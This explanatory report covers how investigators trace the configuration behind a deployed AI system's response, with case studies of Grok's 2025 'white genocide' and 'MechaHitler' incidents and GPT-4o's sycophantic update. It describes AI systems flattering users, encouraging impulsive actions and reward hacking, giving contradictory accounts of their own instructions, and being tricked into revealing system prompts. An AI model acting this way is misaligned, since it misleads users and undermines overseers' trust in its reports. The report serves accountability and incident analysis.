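# Tracing Which Configuration Was Active When a Deployed AI Model Acted

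## What shapes a deployed model's behavior and what an investigator must recover

A deployed AI model is one that a company has put into service, for instance as a public chat assistant, a coding tool or a customer-service agent. Most such systems run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Training fixes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn input into output. The model's behavior also depends on the instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message, the tools available to the model, the documents and notes that software has fetched, and the settings under which the model runs. Companies can change all of these without retraining the model, and they do not always announce the changes.

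Tracing a configuration means establishing which of these were in place when the model produced a particular response. Investigators usually need to do this after something has gone wrong, for example when an assistant has promised money that the company does not owe, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) has deleted files nobody asked it to touch. The investigators may be the company's own engineers, a customer's lawyer, a regulator or an outside researcher, and they rarely start from the same records.

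### One request, from message to answer

In an invented example, an online shop for outdoor gear runs a refund assistant on a model rented from an AI developer. The shop's policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery. A customer writes that a pair of boots split after seven weeks and asks for the money back, and the assistant answers that a full refund is on its way. The software around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and handles its output is called the harness, or scaffolding. Between the customer's message and the assistant's answer, the harness carried out a series of steps, any of which could have changed the answer.

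The shop's engineers choose the model by writing a model ID into each request they send to the developer's API, the interface through which outside programs reach the model. They can change the ID at any time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every Claude model ID stands for a single fixed snapshot, and new weights ship under a new ID. But Anthropic also accepts shorter aliases for some earlier models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5. These point to the most recent dated snapshot, so a log that records only the alias does not show which weights ran.

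In consumer apps, more people and systems affect which model responds. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a menu entry, "Latest", that selected GPT-6.2 in accounts with the newest menu and GPT-6 in accounts with the older one. ChatGPT automatically switched subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Administrators of company workspaces could further restrict the list of available models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an earlier design, from August 2025, in which a router automatically chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity and the tools it needed. OpenAI trained the router continuously on users' behavior, so the router also had different versions.

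The harness then assembles the system prompt, the instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's message. The shop writes its own and can edit it in minutes. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a request includes tools, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration, the deployer's text and some standard wording of Anthropic's. For such a request, an investigator who has only the shop's file does not have the full system prompt.

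Anthropic writes the system prompt for its own apps and publishes some of it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, turned Anthropic's archive, which reaches back to July 2024, into a version history and compared the prompts of February 5 and April 16, 2026. Most outsiders cannot do this much with any other assistant. The record is still partial. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use versions that Anthropic does not publish there.

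A spec is a written statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Unlike a prompt, it can shape the model during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists agreement with the Model Spec among the factors the company considers when choosing reward signals. A spec used this way has already influenced the weights by the time the customer's message arrives. An investigator therefore needs the edition in use during training, which may differ from the one on the company's website on the day of the incident.

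The harness also gives the model a definition of each tool, which includes its name, a description of what it does and its parameter format. The refund assistant might have one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a model uses tools, so rewording a description can change behavior about as surely as rewording the prompt. The shop does not write all of these definitions, because third parties also offer tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026), under which the harness requests a list of tools from an outside server. When the list changes, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one to the harnesses that have subscribed to them.

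Because the wording is "should," either side may fail to comply. In a forum thread under the heading *MCP*, users of the code editor Cursor discussed how it failed to act on such notices in the middle of a session. When that happens, the server's current tool list differs from the list in the model's input, and only the list in the input could have affected what the model did. Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to the next, but a third party can still change it at any time without anyone at the shop editing anything.

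Retrieved content is text that the harness fetches during a task, from a search, a document store or saved memory, and adds to the model's input. The shop controls its help articles, but customers supply most of the saved memory, and anyone who can publish a web page can supply a search result. Retrieved content can differ with every request, and it can affect the model's behavior. OpenAI reported that saved user memory had in some cases worsened GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

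Once the input is complete, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and sampling logic draws one. Settings determine how random the draw is and how long the model reasons before it answers. The deployer can choose some of these settings and the developer supplies the defaults, but only the developer runs the underlying systems. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. However, the same document says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. An investigator therefore needs to recover more than the "configuration" covered by that promise.

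The last component is the safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or harmful outputs. On Anthropic's Fable models, they run on every user request and can change which model answers. Flagged requests about biology go to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers check memory, connected services, search results and files as well as the typed message, so a sentence in a document the user never opened can trigger a switch. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can also switch models automatically for safety, among other reasons. The shop might add its own filter, such as one that blocks any reply containing a competitor's name.

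Whether anyone notices a switch depends on the harness. Anthropic's apps now label the answer with the model that gave it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event and left the answer text unmarked. Outside testers of Fable 5 therefore had to search the logs to separate Opus 4.8's answers from Fable 5's, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For one category, requests about developing frontier language models, the safeguards were at first invisible to users. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a Hacker News thread, quotes the company's announcement that it would show those switches too.

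### A configuration for each request

The effective configuration is everything besides the user's message that shaped one particular response, as it stood when the system produced that response. For a request *r* it can be written as a list:

C(*r*) = (weights, system prompt, tool definitions, retrieved content, earlier turns and tool results, settings, filters)

The index *r* matters more than the entries because most large deployments have no single configuration for June 3, or even for 14:02 on June 3.

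Two users can get different versions of a model at the same time during a gradual rollout, in which a company moves users to a new version in batches so that it can stop if something breaks. The same happens in an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI describes an A/B test on a small number of users as a regular step before it launches a model update. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the purchase of Statsig, whose platform OpenAI was already using for A/B tests and feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on or off for chosen users without a new release. Where flags decide which prompt or model a user gets, an investigator needs the record of who had which flag as well as the prompt itself.

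Such differences are common enough that companies mention them in product notes. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mentioned that some Plus and Pro users might get it from a default preset that gave others GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a while the same question could go through a different version of the classifier depending on where a customer had bought access. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints in spring 2026 to several changes that had looked from outside like one vague decline but had each reached a different portion of traffic on a different schedule.

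Indexing by user or by conversation is also too coarse. After ChatGPT retired GPT-5 in February 2026, old conversations continued on newer equivalents, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that answers may differ when a user resumes an old conversation. A single chat can therefore contain responses from two models. A safety switch in Anthropic's apps can also split a conversation between models, because the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back.

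For the invented shop, the list might look like this for two customers who write in the same minute with the same complaint.

| Component | Who controls it | Customer A, 14:02 | Customer B, 14:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer builds them, shop selects the ID | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 3 |
| System prompt | Shop | Revision 42, with a new line: "settle complaints generously" | Revision 41, without the line |
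| Tool definitions | Shop; a delivery firm for parcel tracking | Order lookup, refund, tracking | The same |
| Retrieved help article | Shop | Old article: 60 days for returns | Current article: 30 days |
| Saved memory | Harness, from the customer's earlier chats | "Received an exception in March" | Empty |
| Tool results | Shop's order system | Lookup timed out, no delivery date | Delivery date found |
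| Sampling and reasoning settings | Shop, within the developer's limits | Default | Default |
| Safety classifiers | Developer | Not triggered | Not triggered |

Customer A gets the promise of a refund, and customer B gets a polite refusal.

### Identification, attribution and replay

If the shop has kept all of this and nobody disputes it, the shop has answered the question of *identification*, which is what was active when the model responded. That is already very useful for many purposes. For example, it shows that an outdated article was still in the document store, so the shop can remove the article immediately.

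It does not show why the assistant promised the refund. Finding the cause is *attribution*, and customer A's column contains at least four candidates: the new line about generosity, the old article, the note about an exception, and the missing delivery date. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system, contextual and cognitive ones. It includes an example close to the missing delivery date, in which a support agent falls back on generic advice when a rate limit blocks its view of the customer's orders. Any of the four might have been enough alone, or it might have taken two together. Because a model's output is partly random, the promise might also have been a rare output that the same configuration would produce once in a thousand times.

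If the shop assigned customers to the two prompts at random, it can use the A/B test that made the record messy to compare rates. If, for example, promises that violate policy appear in 3% of refund chats under revision 42 and 0.2% under revision 41, the new line raised the rate fifteenfold. At least (3 − 0.2)/3, or about 93%, of the bad promises under revision 42 would then not have happened under revision 41. This is strong evidence about the prompt, and enough for the shop to decide whether to withdraw the line. It is weaker evidence about customer A, whose chat also contained the old article, which most of the others presumably did not, so it is still unclear whether this promise would have happened under revision 41.

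The shop could try to find out by *replay*, which means running a recorded case again with the same configuration or with one part changed. If the change is to remove a component, such as a line of a prompt, and measure how behavior shifts, researchers call it an *ablation*. The shop would remove the generous line, keep everything else, run the chat several hundred times, and count the promises. It would then do the same with the article and the memory note.

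Even with a complete record, the shop may be unable to replay the case, because the developer may have retired the model or changed a router or classifier inside its systems. A live order lookup that timed out in June will probably succeed in July unless the shop saved the failed result and can feed it back in. If a replay is possible and the unchanged case yields the promise in nine runs out of ten, the shop has learned that the configuration as a whole reliably produces the fault, but it still has to find the part responsible.

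### The model's own account of its instructions

The cheapest way to find out what instructions a model was following is to ask it. The answer is weak evidence.

A model's reply about its own configuration is more output from the same system. The model has no access to the deployer's logs and can at best repeat what is in its input. That input normally doesn't include the snapshot ID, A/B test group, sampling settings or classifier verdict unless somebody wrote them in. Anthropic's app prompt does give Claude information about the company's current models and products. So when a model names itself correctly, it may be copying a line in the prompt, and if the deployer had forgotten to update that line, the model would give the wrong name just as confidently. An unverified complaint on OpenAI's community forum gives two pieces of evidence for a silent switch of models: a sentence in which the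 model names itself as GPT-5.5-mini, and a debug panel showing one model in the request and another in the response. The panel is the one worth pursuing because it bears directly on the routing.

A model asked to recite its system prompt may repeat it word for word, paraphrase it, leave parts out, follow an instruction to keep it private, or invent plausible text. A reader cannot tell which of these happened from a single reply. Matching wording across many fresh sessions makes invention less likely, and a recited line is a useful lead that someone with access can check against the stored prompt.

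Investigators question the model after the event, often days later. By then a rollout may have reached the account or the chat may have passed to a newer model, in which case they are questioning a system that did not produce the response. The relevant material can also disappear within a single session. In spring 2026 a bug in Claude Code removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input at every turn, and Claude, in Anthropic's words, carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing." If a user had asked for an explanation at that point, Claude could only have reconstructed one from the visible actions. On the Fable models, some questions of this kind get no answer because Anthropic's classifiers block requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, and no other model answers instead.

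## Grok in 2025: two changes to its instructions and a public prompt repository

A model's own account of its instructions is weak evidence, so outsiders would rather read the instructions themselves. In May 2025, after an embarrassing incident, Elon Musk's AI company xAI began publishing instructions for its chatbot, Grok. A second incident two months later gave outsiders a chance to check how useful the published instructions were. Both incidents involved Grok, which people can use privately in an app or publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. A user who types "@grok" in a post on X gets a public reply from a bot of that name, which has its own system prompt.

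### The prompt change of May 14

Early on May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to people who had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and how much a baseball player had earned. When users complained, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC replicated the replies, so they were very unlikely to be a rare accident of sampling.

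Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15 it announced that "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 AM Pacific on May 14, had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic." (xAI wrote "PST," but California was on daylight time, so the stated time could be off by an hour when compared with server logs.) The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code along with its revision history. It also promised tighter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

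xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly disregarded sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In a since-deleted post that Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had pushed a prompt change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." The same post said that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

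xAI did not disclose the text of the May instruction or who had added it. The wording in circulation came from Grok. In the version that AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes, the instruction was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to bring in that perspective "even if the query is unrelated." This fits the behavior very well. It also includes a call for skepticism toward "mainstream narratives," which might explain why Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll a day later, as The Decoder suggested. But Grok's replies contradicted each other. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, and it told other users that it had instructions to do so. DeepLearning.AI, in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, accordingly called Grok an unreliable reporter. AI Futures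 Project also mentions a suggestion that the instruction came in through a peripheral tool. In that case even a complete copy of the system prompt would not have contained it.

### The code update of July 7

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly." By July 8 it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler," sometimes without being prompted toward Nazi themes, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces the explanation xAI gave on the night of July 11.

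According to xAI, an update to a code path "upstream" of the bot went live at about 11 PM Pacific on July 7 and unintentionally appended eleven deprecated instructions. xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments." It named three lines as the main culprits:

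- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct."
- Grok should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging," and leave out information that the post already contains.

xAI's explanation of how these lines did the damage is plausible. The bot's input included earlier posts in the thread. If those posts were hateful and the instructions said to match their tone, the likeliest reply was hateful as well. xAI added that the lines had led the bot to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging. After deleting the appended set, the company simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that the problem was gone.

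However, xAI did not say how many runs it made, how often each version produced a hateful reply, or whether any of the three lines was enough on its own to cause such replies. The appended instructions also told Grok to be "maximally based," internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions, and xAI did not explain why it had ruled out that line as a cause.

xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" has some outside support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No* (2025), noted at the time that by all reports the private version of Grok was behaving normally while the public bot was not. If both ran on the same weights, the cause must have been elsewhere in the bot's configuration, but xAI did not say which weights either was using.

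### The blamed lines and the repository

By July the prompt repository had been open for about seven weeks, so outsiders could compare xAI's explanation with its published prompts.

| Date (Pacific time) | Public repository | Bot on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | Does not exist yet | Replies about "white genocide" |
| Mid-May | Opens, with no trace of the May instruction | Normal answers resume |
| July 4 to 6 | Gains a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims | Antisemitic reply about Hollywood on July 6 |
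| July 7, 11 PM | No line about being "not afraid to offend" | Code update appends that line and ten others |
| July 8 | Loses the "politically incorrect" line | Praise of Hitler; xAI disables the bot |

Willison reported that the first of the three blamed lines appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts, but did not report on the other two. The reproduced statement gives that first line in two slightly different wordings, so an exact search for one would miss the other. Searching for a short phrase such as "afraid to offend" would find both.

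The repository did contain a similar-sounding line. According to PolitiFact, xAI changed its public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Some observers blamed this line when the scandal broke. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed it on July 8. Days later, the company blamed the unpublished line about offending people and did not mention the published one. Its revised prompts again encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided there was good evidence for them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI may have tested the published line and found it harmless, but it released no results showing this.

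The mismatch does not show that xAI invented the line it blamed. A commenter in the forum thread *X Reveals Grok System Prompt* pointed out in May that the repository had opened with a single commit, or saved revision, and so contained no earlier history. Any instructions xAI had retired before then would be missing. The appended set does seem related to the published prompts, because one of its lines calls Grok "extremely skeptical," a phrase that TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes from the prompts released in May.

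Still, the repository would have given no warning to someone watching it on the night of July 7. It was no help with the May incident either, because xAI had already restored the earlier prompt when it published the first versions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* described those versions as essentially technical instructions, with no evidence of political influence.

### What a published prompt proves

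A published prompt is useful because it proves that on a certain date the company said it was using that text. AI Futures Project, which wants all developers to publish their prompts, acknowledges that a company could publish one prompt and use another. But it argues that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that legal protection for whistleblowers would make such a lie even riskier. xAI has also used the repository as intended. On July 15, after Grok 4 had picked up the "MechaHitler" meme through a web search, the company adjusted the prompts and posted the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025).

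Outsiders can also use published prompts to run experiments. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using prompts xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, although they still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

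This is good evidence that the published wording can change Grok's answers. It is weaker evidence about any particular reply on X, because a test through the API does not reproduce the bot's upstream code or the thread the bot was replying to.

The published file is a template that xAI's servers fill in before the model receives it. A sentence about web search is left out if the "disable_search" setting is on, and a passage on memory appears only if "enable_memory" is on. By November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the repository had separate prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, an "Explain" feature and the bot on X, as well as text that xAI inserts ahead of requests through its API. To produce a reply, the servers have to pick a file, apply the settings, and add the thread and any search results. Other code may then add more text, as it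 did on July 7. Outsiders can read the template, but they can't see which settings were on for a given reply or what text other code added.

Willison criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and recommended updating it automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. Automation would prevent delays and forgotten updates, but it probably would not have revealed the July change because, according to xAI, other code added the old instructions, not a new version of the prompt. Only a record of the complete input, saved as it reached the model, would reliably have included them.

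Asking a model to recite its system prompt is a less reliable way to check the published version if the model can look that version up, because a match no longer independently confirms that the company is using it. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan, could not get it to show its system prompt, and Willison at first thought this was deliberate secrecy. Another user then extracted what looked like a prompt, and Willison added two other possibilities. The app might have failed to display the special tags in the prompt, or Grok 4 Heavy might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

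Even a complete and accurate prompt is only one part of the effective configuration. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that other controls were responsible, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for transparency about those controls too.

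### How current the published prompts are in 2026

Anthropic has published prompts for longer than xAI and has kept them more current. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes Anthropic's prompt pages as of September 2026. Each model had a separate page with dated versions. The page for Haiku 4.5, for instance, had the original prompt of October 15, 2025 and a revision of January 18, 2026. Anthropic had also published the prompt for Fable 5.1, then a new model. Willison now runs a program that checks these pages daily and saves any changes, so outsiders no longer depend only on Anthropic for the history. For older prompts, though, the dates in Willison's archive come from Anthropic.

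Anthropic's record has the same kind of gap as xAI's. The published prompt for Fable 5 contained rules for a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, and the prompt for Fable 5.1 does not mention the tool. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the reply described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to blocks of text that the app adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are enabled. If that is right, a reader comparing the two published prompts would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rules. This rests only on the model's output, though it is consistent with Anthropic's notice about unpublished versions. According to Willison, Anthropic also publishes nothing comparable for Claude Code or its Cowork product.

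xAI's repository seems to have fallen out of use. In September 2026 the company's xAI page on GitHub gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the prompt repository's last update. That was one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The company had updated other repositories that same September, and by then xAI had also released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. It is hard to believe that it introduced both without changing a prompt. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute had found that xAI and Anthropic were the only two of eight developers to publish prompts for their leading systems. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to do so for its chat products.

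xAI has been more open about its coding agent, Grok Build. In July 2026, after users discovered that the agent could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage, xAI published its code, including the system prompts. As Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, observed, the release was once again a single commit without history. But it covers the harness as well as the prompts, so outsiders can read the code that assembles the agent's input on the user's machine. They never had this for the bot on X.

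### The dispute over responsibility

Many critics did not accept xAI's explanations. After the May incident, AI Futures Project described skeptics who wondered why one company had so many rogue employees, and who pointed out that its owner was a white South African with strong political views. DiResta argued in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that AI systems express their makers' choices, and that the public needs assurance that owners are not quietly steering them to suit their own politics.

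The critics have a point about the wording. Calling a change "unauthorized" means that it lacked permission, but doesn't explain why xAI's systems allowed one person to rewrite a public bot's instructions without review, three months after a similar case. Calling the fault "upstream" identifies where it was, but xAI owned both the upstream code and the deprecated instructions.

The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account of the July incident "easily falsified," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. KnowTechie reported that he cited cases in which Grok started the hateful content without provocation. Such cases are strong evidence against Musk's remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," but weaker evidence against xAI's fuller statement, which also blamed instructions to be engaging and unafraid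 of giving offense. Mowshowitz warned that posts can contain invisible instructions, so screenshots are unreliable evidence that nobody provoked the bot.

The dates are a bigger problem for xAI's explanation. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Upgraded AI Is Spewing Antisemitic Propaganda* quotes a reply of July 6 in which Grok passed on theories that Jewish Hollywood leaders had promoted "progressive, anti-traditional themes." A user had drawn this out with leading questions, but Grok posted it the day before the update that xAI blamed, so the update cannot have caused it. At most, the appended lines explain why Grok's posts got so much worse on July 8.

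The rest may have other causes. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that about two days before the worst replies, xAI had removed published lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and search results. Mowshowitz doubted that a published prompt line alone could have had this much effect and suspected fine-tuning, though he was writing before xAI disclosed the appended instructions. The end of the behavior does not show which cause was responsible, because xAI made several changes within days. It removed the published line, said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted, deleted the appended instructions and rebuilt the system around the bot.

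xAI's internal records could settle much of this. For the May incident, the most useful would be the exact edit, the account that made it, the log of the review step, and any messages in which someone asked for the change. If a senior person had requested it, "unauthorized" would be misleading.

The first check on xAI's explanation for July is to read the complete input behind a few replies from just before and just after 11 PM on July 7. If xAI is right, the eleven lines appear only in the inputs to the later replies, and an hourly count of hateful replies should jump at about that time. Outsiders could once have made a rough count from the public posts, but the Grok account announced during the incident that it was removing the inappropriate ones, so a reliable count now depends on whether X or xAI kept copies. xAI could also publish its ablation results and extend the tests to four versions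 of the bot: with and without the appended lines, and with and without the prompt changes of the July 4 weekend. If the worst replies became common only when both were present, the prompt changes were a second cause that xAI left out.

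## GPT-4o in April 2025: new weights, a revised prompt and a rollback within a week

xAI blamed the July incident on added instructions and ruled out the underlying model. Three months earlier, OpenAI had traced a fault to new weights, although one of its employees had at first pointed to the prompt. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most widely used model, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which it considered a possible risk to users' mental health.

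### Six days under one name

OpenAI's May 2 postmortem has enough dates to work out which weights and system prompt ChatGPT was using. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It revised the system prompt late that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier weights. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

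| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt | Does the time identify the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version, except for a small A/B test group | Original | Almost always |
| April 24 to 25 | Earlier or updated, depending on the user | Original | No |
| April 26 to late April 27 | Updated | Original | Yes |
| Late April 27 until the rollback began on April 28 | Updated | Revised | Yes, if the exact time is known |
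| April 28 to 29, during the rollback | Updated or earlier | Revised | No |
| After the rollback | Earlier version | Not disclosed | Only the weights |

Users saw the name "GPT-4o" throughout. For a saved conversation from April 24 to 29, the date alone is enough to identify both the weights and the prompt only on Saturday, April 26. For Sunday, an investigator also needs the time and time zone, because late Sunday evening in California is already Monday in UTC, the standard time that many server logs use.

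During the rollout and the rollback, the exact time of a response is not enough to establish which weights produced it. The user's subscription helps a little. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback had reached all free users and that paying users would "hopefully" follow later that day. For any other conversation on those days, only a record made with each response could identify the weights.

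OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* would not have helped much in identifying the active configuration. The April 25 entry lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds." Sunday's prompt revision has no entry. The headings also don't show which component changed. "Improvements to GPT-4o" on April 25 referred to new weights, while "Improvement to GPT-4o" on May 12 referred to an edit to the system instructions about generating images.

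It is also unclear which weights OpenAI restored. OpenAI called them "the previous GPT-4o version," which suggests the update of March 27. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as the snapshot of November 20, 2024, which was two updates older. The article may be mistaken, since the March update had no dated name in the API when OpenAI announced it. The difference matters because Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery. If the March update had contributed, restoring it would have left part of the problem in place.

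OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to list their known limitations, but its record since has been mixed. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The release notes list the withdrawal but not the deployment.

By 2026 the notes were more specific. In an entry on January 22, OpenAI said it had changed GPT-5.2's system prompt. In another on February 4, it acknowledged that it had unintentionally lowered a setting for how long GPT-5.2 reasons, and said it had restored it. But OpenAI still updates models without renaming them, as it did with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

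### OpenAI's explanation of the flattery

OpenAI makes updates like the one in April by training the model further, which changes the weights. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much each one counts.

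OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. In April these included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

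An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total and the primary signal the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Now suppose a second change adds another signal, also weighted at 20%, on which the answers score the same as they do on users' ratings. Either change alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but together they reduce the primary signal's share to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the incident as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a feedback mechanism to win superficial approval.

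The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI offered it only as an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part." It did not publish results from versions of the model trained without one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed or whether it would have been enough on its own. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

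The role of memory is even less clear, partly because memory could have mattered in two ways. Better use of memory was one of the changes that went into training, so it could have affected the weights. Saved memories could also have affected later conversations directly, as OpenAI observed in some cases. The update also changed when ChatGPT saved memories, so it may have saved some during those days that it otherwise would not have. OpenAI did not say whether it removed any of these when it restored the earlier weights. If they remained, some users' configurations after the rollback still differed from those before April 24.

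OpenAI's tests before the launch had not caught the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off," but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because it partly measured success by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, suggested that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but annoy people once they are everywhere.

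### What the extracted prompts could show

During the rollback, outsiders looked for the cause in the system prompt. They had good reason to, because OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin had written that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's prompts, so Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, asked whether anyone had extracted the text from before and after the fix. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had done so by tricking the model into revealing it.

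The earlier prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The later one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported the comparison as a way to identify changes that could have caused the flattery, but added that the causes probably went deeper than a few words in the prompt.

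OpenAI later told people that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and Willison added a correction. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI disputed the line's effect but not its existence, which also suggests that the extracted text was genuine at that point.

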